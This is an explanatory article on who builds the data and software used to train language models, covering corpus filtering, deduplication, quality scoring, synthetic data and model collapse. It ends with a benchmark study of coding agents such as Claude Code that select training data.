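# Who builds AI training data and machine-learning frameworks, and whether that work can be automated

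## What goes into training an AI model, and which people supply it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to make these predictions from training data, using software that runs on large numbers of specialised chips. Building a model therefore requires both producing and cleaning data and writing and maintaining software. The most important part of that software is the machine-learning framework, the library researchers use to define and train models. Until recently people did most of this work, but AI systems now do a growing share. Because this work produces the next AI systems, how much of it they can take over affects how fast AI improves.

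### From raw web pages to an assistant

Companies that sell language models seldom publish how they made them, but a few research groups publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, announced a fully open model project called OLMo in May 2023, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a later model in that series, from its web data to its final tests.

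The Ai2 team began with 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents, and filtering and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team added scientific PDFs, computer code, mathematics pages and encyclopedia articles, then drew a training mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens from the combined material (a token is a word or a fragment of one). About three quarters of the mixture came from web pages. This step needs programs that extract text from web pages and PDFs, small classifiers that sort documents by language, topic and quality, and a tool that finds duplicates among billions of files. The team wrote the duplicate-finding tool itself.

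Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a set of random numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that really follows in the text. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity to maximise as

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is a token, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the parameters. The text supplies its own right answers, so nobody has to label anything, and that is why a corpus can run to trillions of tokens. It is also the expensive part. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Some 47 of those days went on pretraining and two short stages that follow it. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million.

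One of the short stages, midtraining, keeps the same objective but narrows the data to material such as mathematics problems, code and worked answers. The choice of this data matters a great deal, even though the amount is small. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens (under 2% of the total) raised the average score on a group of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the form of test questions. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining partly because it has an outsized effect on evaluation results.

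The result so far is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of requests with good responses written by people or other models. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of responses to the same request, which makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one.

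Reinforcement learning instead needs tasks that each come with a way to score attempts. The simplest scorer is a verifier, a program that checks the answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes training on 56,339 prompts with requirements that a short program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. When no program can judge the answer, a rubric replaces the verifier. In one of the methods that *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares, a second language model judges whether each answer satisfies a checklist.

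*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of how a model learns from scores. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the training compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other 15. Attempts that beat the average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The researchers therefore kept only prompts on which their starting models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. So people who write training tasks have to supply a reliable way to check attempts and set the right difficulty, which changes as models improve.

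Developers evaluate models throughout this process. A full training run for every decision about data was too expensive for the Ai2 team, so it trained and tested small models instead. Small models answer many mathematics and coding questions no better than chance, which hides any difference between two corpora. The team therefore also measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, which rises before the model starts getting questions right. The team's test suite for base models has 43 tasks. It did not run Olmo 3 on four additional benchmarks before release, to guard against tuning the model to its own tests.

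Newer models are trained in broadly the same stages. *Apertus 1.5*, a fully open model from Swiss universities, went through further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and then preference tuning (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). Olmo 3 went through the last two in the opposite order.

### The software underneath

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and following one multiplication shows what each layer of the software does. Suppose a passage has 8,192 tokens and the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Call this table X. The model multiplies it by a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 learned weights to get Y = XW, in which every entry is a sum of 4,096 products:

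Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wₖⱼ

That makes about 275 billion multiplications and additions, for one weight matrix and one passage.

The graphics processor, or GPU, is at the bottom. It is a chip with thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time, a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Most AI developers use Nvidia's chips, but the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on GPUs from Nvidia's rival AMD.

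A kernel is the small program that carries out the multiplication on the chip. It cuts Y into tiles, and for each one it brings the matching pieces of X and W into fast memory, multiplies them, adds up the partial sums and writes the finished tile back. A kernel that fetches the same numbers too often leaves the arithmetic units idle, so two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds.

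The compiler sits above the kernel and translates a description of the model into kernels. After a multiplication, a model often applies a simple function to every number in Y. A compiler can merge the two steps into one kernel, which avoids writing Y to slow memory and reading it back.

The researcher writes the multiplication Y = XW in one line, using a framework such as PyTorch or JAX. The framework chooses a suitable kernel for the chip. It also records the operation, because training has to work backward from the model's error to the weights. That takes two more large multiplications, which the researcher doesn't have to write. If G measures how the error changes with Y, then XᵀG measures how it changes with W, and GWᵀ measures how it changes with X and is passed back to earlier layers.

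The top layer is the training library. A big model doesn't fit on one chip, so the library divides the matrices and data among many chips and moves results between them. It also saves the state of the run and restarts it after a crash. Ai2 wrote its own library, OLMo-core, on top of PyTorch, while Xu and colleagues adapted an existing one, Megatron-LM. Some small libraries are made for teaching, such as *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), which also builds on PyTorch.

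Ettinger and colleagues give a measure of how well the layers work together. With PyTorch's compiler and special kernels for some operations, their two models used 43% and 41% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity. More than half of the capacity went unused, even though engineers had carefully tuned the run.

### The people

Five groups supply most of this data and software.

| Group | Product | Where it enters |
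|---|---|---|
| Open-corpus teams | Public text collections and the code that built them | Pretraining |
| Data teams inside AI companies | Private corpora and the mixtures for commercial models | Every training stage |
| Data workers hired through vendors | Written examples, ratings, rubrics and tasks | Post-training and evaluation |
| Framework maintainers | Reviewed changes and working releases of PyTorch, JAX and similar libraries | Framework and compiler |
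| Kernel engineers | Fast GPU programs for single operations | Kernel |

The boundaries between roles are loose. The Ai2 team produced a corpus, a training library and a tool for removing duplicates. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* also lists database, legal and licensing teams among those involved in data work.

### Why the work had low status

For years, machine-learning researchers gave most of their attention to models and algorithms. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on experience at Google to argue that this attention was misplaced. They wrote that only a tiny fraction of the code in many machine-learning systems learns or predicts. The rest collects data, checks it, moves it between programs and keeps the system running. Their best-known diagram, which shows a small black box among much larger ones,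 is an illustration, not a measurement. The often-quoted split of 5% machine-learning code and 95% "glue code" is what they thought a mature system "might" come to. They were also writing before large language models existed. Their explanation of the neglect, which has held up better than the percentages, is that teams rewarded gains in accuracy and gave less credit for deleting a useless feature or making a result reproducible.

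Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, found the same incentives in data work. In 2020 they interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection and road safety. Of these, 92% described at least one "data cascade", a data problem that caused damage later. In one case, developers trained models to detect eye disease on clean images, and the models failed in use when specks of dust appeared in the images. Such faults could take two or three years to show up.

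The interviewees explained why people avoided the work that would have prevented this. Work on models led to publications and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and employers rarely rewarded them. University courses used tidy practice datasets, so graduates had never had to build a dataset themselves. The researchers found part of the sample through their own contacts, and the cascades are self-reported, so 92% is not an estimate for the whole industry. The interviewees' account of motives is specific, though, and agrees with what Sculley and colleagues had seen from the software side.

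To show how much hidden labour there is, people often cite the claim that data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data. In *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data*, Dodds (2020) followed the citations from an IBM product page to a 2018 Harvard Business Review post, then to a 2017 IBM post, and finally to a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data cleaning.

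A chart in CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report*, titled "What data scientists spend the most time doing", gives 60% to cleaning and organising data and 19% to collecting it, a total of 79%. The text below the chart explains that three out of five respondents spent the most time on cleaning. On that reading, the percentages are shares of respondents rather than of working time, and the 60% would include someone who spent 30% of the week on cleaning and less on every other task. ADTmag's *Data Scientists Love Jobs, Dislike What They Do Most* (2016) interpreted the chart this way. Forbes, as quoted by Guess in *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*, reported the percentages as shares of working time and put the sample at about 80 people. The textbook chapter *The central role of data quality* treats the question as ambiguous. The figure of roughly 80% is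 also older than the survey. The CrowdFlower report refers to a New York Times estimate of up to 80%, and Dodds found that the newspaper had given a range of 50 to 80% in 2014, based on interviews and expert estimates.

Later surveys give lower figures. Dodds lists a 2018 survey by Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, in which respondents put 11% of a typical project's time into gathering data and 15% into cleaning it. *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds* summarises a survey by the software company Anaconda that put preparation at about 45%. The estimates therefore range from about a quarter of the time to nearly half, depending on the question. All of these figures are people's recollections of general data-science work, and none measures how much of an AI company's labour goes into training data, so the 80% figure can't be used to estimate what automation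 would save.

### What "automating the work" can mean

For Olmo 3, the Ai2 team wanted to keep private information out of its scientific PDFs. A language model checked the first page of each document for sensitive personal details, and a smaller model identified the type of document. There were well over a hundred million files, more than any group of people could have read, so software took over this operation.

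People still decided what to do with the findings. With help from human annotators, the team chose to keep the kinds of document that their authors meant for the public, so a conference paper that names its author's employer stays, but a bank statement with the same details is removed. The team automated the choice of proportions for its pretraining mixture. It trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula to their scores and used a search program to find the best blend, within categories and tests that people had defined.

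Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. If bank statements turn up in the corpus after release, someone at Ai2 has to find out, work out which rule failed and decide whether to withdraw the data. In software, a compiler can write a kernel for matrix multiplication, and a search program can pick the fastest of a hundred kernels. But the maintainer who accepts one into PyTorch still has to deal with the user whose model, a year later, gives wrong answers on a chip that nobody tested.

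## Building the text corpus for pretraining

The builders of a pretraining corpus write rules, train classifiers and look at samples. Programs then apply those decisions to billions of web pages, most of which the builders never read. Four English-language corpora have papers describing this work in detail: FineWeb, DataComp-LM, Nvidia's ClimbMix, and Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Their builders discarded nearly everything they started with. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) cut a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. The Ai2 team collected 252.6 billion web documents for Dolma 3, and about 3.15 billion of them contributed any text to the final mixture.

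### Crawling, extraction and language

All four corpora draw on Common Crawl, which has a small staff and has collected web pages since 2007. It had published 100 snapshots by mid-2024, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers at a scale few other groups can afford. The Ai2 team ran a smaller crawler for scientific PDFs. It obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not access, and skipped paywalled pages. The crawler collected 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after the later steps.

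A crawled page arrives as HTML, and an extractor has to separate the article from the menus, adverts and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies a text version of each page, but it keeps many of the menus. Li and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the output of three extractors and scored them on CORE, an average over 22 tests where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7, while those trained on text from two specialised extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5. The team chose the extractor that scored 24.1 because it ran eight times faster than the other. Several older public corpora had used Common Crawl's text, which may partly explain their weaker results.

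Next, a small classifier estimates which language each page is in. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. Such classifiers wrongly reject some English pages and accept some in other languages. The Ai2 team had to check its PDFs a second time to catch foreign-language documents that the first check had missed. Far more pages are lost deliberately, because teams building an English corpus discard every page in another language, however good.

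### Rules for discarding pages

Rule-based filters remove pages from blocked sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases. For Dolma 3, these rules and the language check together removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. FineWeb had 36 trillion tokens at the same point.

A filtering rule can work well and still delete too much text. C4, an older public corpus, dropped every line that didn't end in punctuation. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one at a time for FineWeb, this one helped most, but they left it out because it deleted about 30% of the tokens. They kept C4's rule against pages containing a curly bracket, which removed 2.8%. Program code is full of curly brackets, and the team warns that its filters probably left FineWeb short of code.

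To find better filtering rules, the team calculated more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, on a good and a bad version of the same crawl. They used histograms to pick thresholds where the bad version stood out, which gave them 16 candidate rules. They then trained small models on the filtered text and kept three of the rules. One drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Together the three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

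### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each document and drops any document whose hash has already appeared. This step cut Dolma 3 from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. But a news story copied to a second site with a different header has a different hash, so finding it requires measuring how similar the documents are.

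Penedo and colleagues represent a document as the set of all its five-word sequences. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two versions of an article have 900 distinct sequences each and share 800. Together they have 900 + 900 − 800 = 1,000 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 800 / 1,000 = 0.8. Comparing every pair of documents this way is impractical, because 12.8 billion documents make about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

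MinHash avoids the comparison by using a hash function to give every five-word sequence an effectively random number, then recording the smallest number in each document. Every distinct sequence that appears in either of two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two recorded numbers match exactly when that sequence appears in both documents, so the probability of a match is the Jaccard similarity, s.

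One hash function would give a very noisy answer, so the FineWeb team uses 112 and sorts the results into b = 14 bands of r = 8. Two documents become a candidate pair if all eight minimums agree in at least one band. The probability that a given band agrees is sʳ, and the probability that every band fails is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. That leaves

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

For the two versions of the article, each band matches with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.168. All 14 bands fail to match with probability (1 − 0.168)¹⁴, or about 0.08, so the program catches the pair about 92% of the time. It only looks for documents with an identical band, so it never compares unrelated ones.

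The choice of b and r decides which mistakes the program makes. RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, used 450 bands of 20:

| Similarity | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |

RefinedWeb's setting separates similar from dissimilar documents more sharply, but it needs 9,000 hashes per document, 80 times as many as FineWeb's. The FineWeb team accepted more errors to save computation. Errors can also spread because the program chains matches together. If A matches C and C matches B, then A and B land in the same group even if they differ, and the program keeps only one document from the group. For Dolma 3, the Ai2 team calculated the true similarity between documents in each group before deleting any. This step removed another 23% of documents, and a search for long repeated passages then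 cut 14% of the remaining text.

The FineWeb team also found that removing more duplicates can make a corpus worse. They first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest, which left 4 trillion tokens but barely improved the models trained on them. To find out why, the team trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 snapshot that had survived and another on the text that the process had deleted, and the model trained on the deleted text did better. A page from 2013 survived only if nothing like it appeared in a later snapshot, and much of what survived was adverts and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better models. Filtering with the C4 rules and the team's own three then reduced FineWeb to its final 15 trillion tokens.

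Small tests are also a poor guide to deduplication. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus in which every document appears 100 times. A random sample of 1 billion tokens from it contained almost no repeats, so a small model trained on that sample would show no harm from duplication.

### Scoring quality

Rules catch broken pages, but many well-formed pages are still of little use for training. A quality classifier learns to tell good examples from ordinary web text, and somebody has to choose the good examples. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples, and kept the top-scoring 10% of their corpus. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the result scored 35.7 on CORE when the positives came from Wikipedia, 34.7 when they were pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 41.0 when they were written instructions with answers, plus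 popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Keeping the top 20% instead of the top 10% lowered that last score to 38.7.

The simple classifier also beat more elaborate methods. In tests, smaller models trained on the documents it selected scored 30.2, compared with 28.6 when a language model was used to rate each document's usefulness and 27.5 with no quality filter. Li and colleagues found that people's ratings of documents were of limited value for picking good training data. So people contribute more by choosing the examples and running the tests than by grading individual pages.

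To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the FineWeb team had Meta's language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team prompted it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, and it scored all of FineWeb in 6,000 GPU-hours. The team kept pages that scored 3 or more, which discarded 91% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, up from 33%, and 57% on ARC, a set of science questions, up from 46%. The small model's 82% accuracy measures its agreement with Llama's ratings, which may themselves be wrong. The filter also shifted the corpus away from business, entertainment and travel.

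A classifier that works on raw web text can make a model worse when it is used to select from text that is already clean. In *AutoData*, a paper about AI agents that search for selection rules, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) applied the DataComp-LM method to ClimbMix, which is already clean. Their largest model scored 24.7 on CORE when trained on text the classifier selected and 26.1 when trained on text selected at random.

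Quality scores can also determine how many times a page appears in training. The Ai2 team included the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, uses the number of copies of a page on the web as an indirect sign of quality, and gives pages with more than 1,000 duplicates a weight of 10. Teams lose this information if they remove duplicates without counting them.

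### Mixing sources and removing test questions

Corpus builders often add books, encyclopedias, papers and code to web text. Li and colleagues tested a common recipe of two-thirds web text and one-third other sources. The recipe raised the CORE score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when they used their own filtered web text.

The Ai2 team chose its mixture using small proxy models of 30 million parameters each, about five for every category of text. The search favoured science and software, and results improved on most of the 54 tests but got worse on 13. When the team optimised for a different group of tests, the search produced a different mixture, so the people who pick the tests also influence the subject matter of the corpus.

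*CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also automated the choice of categories. Its program converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar documents into about 1,000 clusters, drops the poor clusters and merges the rest. It then trains 64 proxy models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts the score of any mixture, and uses the predictions to choose another 32 mixtures and then another 16. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the winning mixture averaged 60.4% on a group of reasoning tests, against 57.9% for random selection and 59.4% for the best rival method. To make the ClimbMix dataset, the team sorted 1.2 trillion tokens into 20 clusters and drew 400 billion from them.

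The last step is to remove test questions, since training a model on the answers inflates its score. The Ai2 team did this only for midtraining and the stage after it, because earlier research had found that models memorise most near the end of training. Its program looks for word sequences that match a test question, then checks how far the match extends on each side. An early version missed one test entirely because of a formatting problem. The final version found complete test sets inside public datasets from other groups.

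The effect of these leaks on scores varies. Some of Olmo 3's scores fell substantially after the cleaning. But its score rose on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely, perhaps because the leaked copies used a different format from the test. Li and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions and answer options they found in their corpus, and their model's score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions probably don't explain their results on that test. Methods that match wording will still miss rephrased questions.

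### Who builds the corpora and who pays

| Corpus | Final size in tokens | People credited | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 8 | Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets |
| DataComp-LM | 3.8 trillion | 59 | Universities, companies, foundations and public research agencies |
| Dolma 3 | 5.9 trillion | 67, for the whole Olmo 3 model | Ai2 |
| ClimbMix | 400 billion | 14 | Nvidia |

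These author counts don't measure hours worked. The Olmo 3 list includes people who worked only on later stages. ClimbMix's 14 authors started from two existing corpora, one from Nvidia and one from Hugging Face. None of the four papers lists an author from Common Crawl, although all four corpora depend on its work.

Much of the money goes on experiments to test decisions about the data. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 models, which took about 80,000 GPU-hours. That would cost about $160,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for the same type of chip. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments. Their team included staff from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute, and a German supercomputing centre provided computing time.

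People also make the legal and ethical choices. The FineWeb team replaced email addresses and public IP addresses before release, and the dataset's licence binds users to Common Crawl's terms. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use a strong mathematics dataset, but a Llama model had generated it and its licence carried extra restrictions. They ran the same prompt through Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and got a version they could release freely.

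### What better data is worth

The clearest recent figure for the effect of training data comes from NanoChat, Andrej Karpathy's small open training project. It has a leaderboard for how quickly a training run can match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Meng and colleagues report that replacing the FineWeb-Edu dataset with ClimbMix cut the time by about 27%, more than most changes to the model's design achieve at this scale. A run that took 100 minutes would take 73, so a researcher could do about 37% more runs on the same machines in the same time.

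Some of the gain may not carry over to other uses. NanoChat's measure of success is CORE, which includes HellaSwag and the easier half of ARC. Diao and colleagues used practice questions from those two tests to guide the mixture search in their main experiments. If they did the same for ClimbMix, the corpus has an advantage on this leaderboard. The runs are also tiny and use only about 2% of ClimbMix, so the result is weak evidence of data's share of AI progress as a whole.

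Larger models show gains too. A 7-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on their corpus beat Meta's Llama 2 of the same size by 5 points on MMLU, using a seventh of the computation. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu reached an MMLU score of 33.6% after 38 billion tokens, while those trained on the next-best public corpus needed about 300 billion. However, MMLU resembles a school exam, and FineWeb-Edu's builders had selected for school-like text.

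### Text that models rewrite

In the newest automated step, a language model rewrites web pages as clear explanations or lists of questions and answers. This makes mediocre pages usable and adds to the limited supply of good text. The Ai2 team used only natural text for the first stage of pretraining, but about 58% of its 100-billion-token midtraining mixture was synthetic.

To test each candidate dataset, the team gave a partly trained model a short extra run, usually on half new data and half web text. Mathematics pages rewritten by Qwen3 raised the model's GSM8K score by 27.4 points over its score before the run. But four of the five synthetic subsets in Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia corpus, did worse than natural text, and only the fifth, which had varied questions and answers, was worth including. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered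 one mathematics score from 6.1 to 4.5. Nemotron-CC is also one of ClimbMix's two sources, so rewritten text may account for part of the NanoChat gain.

### The model-collapse objection

Critics of synthetic data warn of model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output and quality declines. Shumailov and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2024. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their result, indiscriminate training on model output causes defects that later training can't undo: rare events disappear from the model's output, and its range narrows.

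A bell curve shows the mechanism. Suppose a "model" is just a mean and a variance estimated from n data points, and the next model sees only n points drawn from that curve. A small sample tends to miss the extremes, so the standard estimate of the variance (the average squared distance from the sample mean) comes out slightly low. On average it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each time, and after t generations

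E[σₜ²] = σ₀² (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 points per generation, the expected variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 generations. It goes to zero if the process continues, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also reports.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that this set-up discards the real data after the first generation, which no sensible developer would do. They argued that collapse doesn't happen if synthetic text is added to a growing pool that still contains all the real text. Every new model then still learns from the original data, and each new batch of synthetic text is a smaller share of the whole.

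Later work mostly supports them, with conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that accumulating real data reduces it. It also cites a proof that the share of real data has to stay high enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* describes a study in which the error levelled off when the pool of data grew but each model trained on a sample from it. However, Dohmatob and colleagues proved that in some settings as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data.

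These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues were concerned with error that keeps growing from one generation to the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off at a high value shows only the second kind of collapse, which matters more to a company that could have bought or collected better text.

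The theory also leaves out much of what corpus builders do. Their rewriting models usually start from a page that a person wrote. The builders then test the output and discard what doesn't help, as the Ai2 team did with most of Nemotron-CC's synthetic text. Those tests are good evidence that selected synthetic data helps the next model, but they cover only one generation of models and can't show what happens after ten.

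Builders have less control over synthetic text that arrives unlabelled in the crawl. *ForTIFAI* (2025) models this as a web where new human writing keeps appearing but makes up a shrinking share of the text. Filtering by origin would help, but builders would need a reliable way to recognise machine-written text, much of which already passes for human writing. Old crawl snapshots avoid most of the problem. Everything in the DataComp-LM pool, for example, dates from before 2023, so almost all of it is older than ChatGPT, but it contains nothing about the years since.

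## AI agents that select training data

Corpus builders such as the FineWeb team spend much of their effort on trial and error. In 2026 several research groups gave this kind of work to coding agents. The agents ran the experiments reliably and usually beat a random choice of data. Their lead over good existing methods was much smaller, and some gains from late in the search disappeared on tests the search hadn't used.

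### The search loop

An agent starts with a pool of possible training examples and a limit on how many it may use. It inspects the pool and writes a data policy, a program that picks examples. A fixed procedure trains a model on the selection, and a fixed set of tests scores that model. The agent reads the score, revises the policy and tries again. If π is the policy, D the pool, B the limit, M₀ the starting model, T the training procedure and E the tests, the agent is looking for the policy with the highest

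S(π) = E(T(M₀, π(D))), where |π(D)| ≤ B

Only a training run can reveal S for a new policy, so every attempt costs computing time.

Earlier automated methods searched a much smaller space. RegMix, which Meng and colleagues compared with their own agent, only searches for the best proportions of a fixed set of categories. Like the mixture searches for Dolma 3 and ClimbMix, it fits a formula to the results of small models, in this case their loss (how badly they predict text). With documents sorted into 24 topics, the result is 24 proportions. Every page on a topic has the same chance of selection, so RegMix can raise the share of science pages but can't select the better ones.

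In *LLM-AutoDP*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose from a wider but still fixed set of options. The model could clean, rewrite, generate and select examples, using each operation at most once and in any order. This allowed 64 sequences, plus the option of leaving the data alone. The researchers, at the Chinese company Ant Group, wanted to prepare medical data without people reading patients' records. Models trained on the processed data beat models trained on the raw data in over 80% of comparisons.

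An agent that writes its policy as code can use any rule it can program, including rules its designers never thought of.

### Choosing 10,000 examples out of 665,000

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Curation-Bench, a test of how well general-purpose coding agents handle this loop. Its main task is to choose training data for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The agent may choose 10,000 examples, or 1.5%, from a pool of about 665,000 drawn from six sources. Before training, a program rejects any selection that contains too many test questions. Each model trains for one pass over the selected data on a single GPU and is then tested on eight benchmarks. The agent sees all eight results.

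An agent gets ten attempts per session, and the best one counts as its result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.7 model, averaged 33.7 over three sessions.

| Training data | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 0% |
| 10,000 random examples, average of ten draws | 31.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 random examples, best of ten draws | 32.5 | 45% |
| 10,000 chosen with ARDS, a published method | 33.2 | 53% |
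| 10,000 chosen with ICONS, a published method | 33.3 | 54% |
| 10,000 chosen with LESS, a published method | 33.6 | 58% |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code | 33.7 | 59% |
| 100,000 random examples | 33.7 | 59% |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 | 100% |

Training on the whole pool raises the score from 28.8 to 37.1, a gain of 8.3 points. Training on Claude Code's selections raises it to 33.7, a gain of 4.9 points, or 59% of the full gain. Most of that 4.9 comes from training on any 10,000 examples, since a typical random draw gains about 3.1 points (37% of the full gain). Claude Code's selection added the other 1.8 points.

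Some of Claude Code's 1.8-point lead over the average random draw is luck, because an agent that keeps the best of ten attempts benefits from chance. A fairer comparison is with the best of the ten random draws, which scored 0.6 points above their average. Claude Code beat that draw by 1.2 points. OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.4, averaged 33.3, and agents based on two open models averaged 33.2 and 32.8.

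The lead over published methods is even less certain. For ICONS and ARDS, Kang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples at random from larger selections released by the methods' creators, rather than running the methods for a budget of 10,000. This probably understates what the methods can do. They did run LESS, which estimates how much each example would help on the target tests. It came within 0.1 points of Claude Code and used about as much computing as ten attempts by the agent. Scores also vary between runs. When the agent repeated a policy with a different random seed in one session, the score fell by 0.8 points, twice Claude Code's lead over ICONS. So Claude Code matched good published methods on this task but didn't clearly beat them.

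Training on the 10,000 examples Claude Code selected worked about as well as training on 100,000 random ones. But ten attempts with 10,000 examples each also involve training on 100,000 examples in total, so the search doesn't reduce the training needed for the first model. It reduces training overall only if developers can reuse the selection, or the rule behind it, many times.

The results also depended heavily on the pool. With two other models, and with another collection of image questions, Claude Code beat random selection by only 0.4 points. It did much better when selecting from raw web images and captions to train an image-recognition model from scratch. The model trained on Claude Code's selection averaged 16.6% accuracy on 38 tests, compared with 14.7% for the best published filter the researchers tried and 13.4% for the whole pool. Raw web captions often have little to do with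 their images, so a filter has more bad data to remove.

### Why agents mostly changed the proportions

In one typical session, Claude Code began by balancing the sources, adding more images that contain text and dropping all conversations without images. This scored 33.1. On its second attempt, it favored long answers and scored slightly lower. The other eight attempts all changed how many examples came from each source, such as raising one photo collection from 2,500 to 3,000, and the best of them scored 33.7. Claude Code could have written any program, but most of its attempts were the kind of adjustment that RegMix already automates.

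Across all of Claude Code's sessions, only 27% of attempts tried a new kind of policy. This figure is approximate because Opus 4.7, the model that ran the sessions, also labelled the attempts. Kang and colleagues argue that the behaviour makes sense in the short term. Changing a proportion is easy, builds on earlier results and often brings a small gain. A new kind of policy may need new tools, such as a program that measures the model's loss on every example, and the first version may well fail. Small changes therefore look safer when the agent has only ten attempts.

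The agents had enough ideas. When the researchers gave Claude Code a list of possible strategies, the share of attempts with a new kind of policy rose to 43%, but the best score stayed at 34.0. Optional summaries of research papers didn't raise the best score either. The agent wrote plans that mentioned advanced methods, then went back to changing quotas and length limits.

Stricter rules made a bigger difference. In one version, the agent had to base every attempt on a specific published method and implement it in working code. It also had to rotate between types of method and avoid a list of banned simple tricks. Under these rules, 67% of attempts tried a new kind of policy.

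In the best of these sessions, the agent's first five attempts were adapted methods that all scored below random selection. For the sixth, the agent measured the untrained model's loss, or prediction error, on 50,000 examples and kept the 10,000 with the highest loss. The score jumped to 33.7. The agent noted that some of these examples probably had high loss only because they were corrupted. Three attempts later, it also removed the examples whose answers had the very highest loss, and the score reached 34.9. ARDS and ICONS scored 34.1 and 34.5 with ten times as much data.

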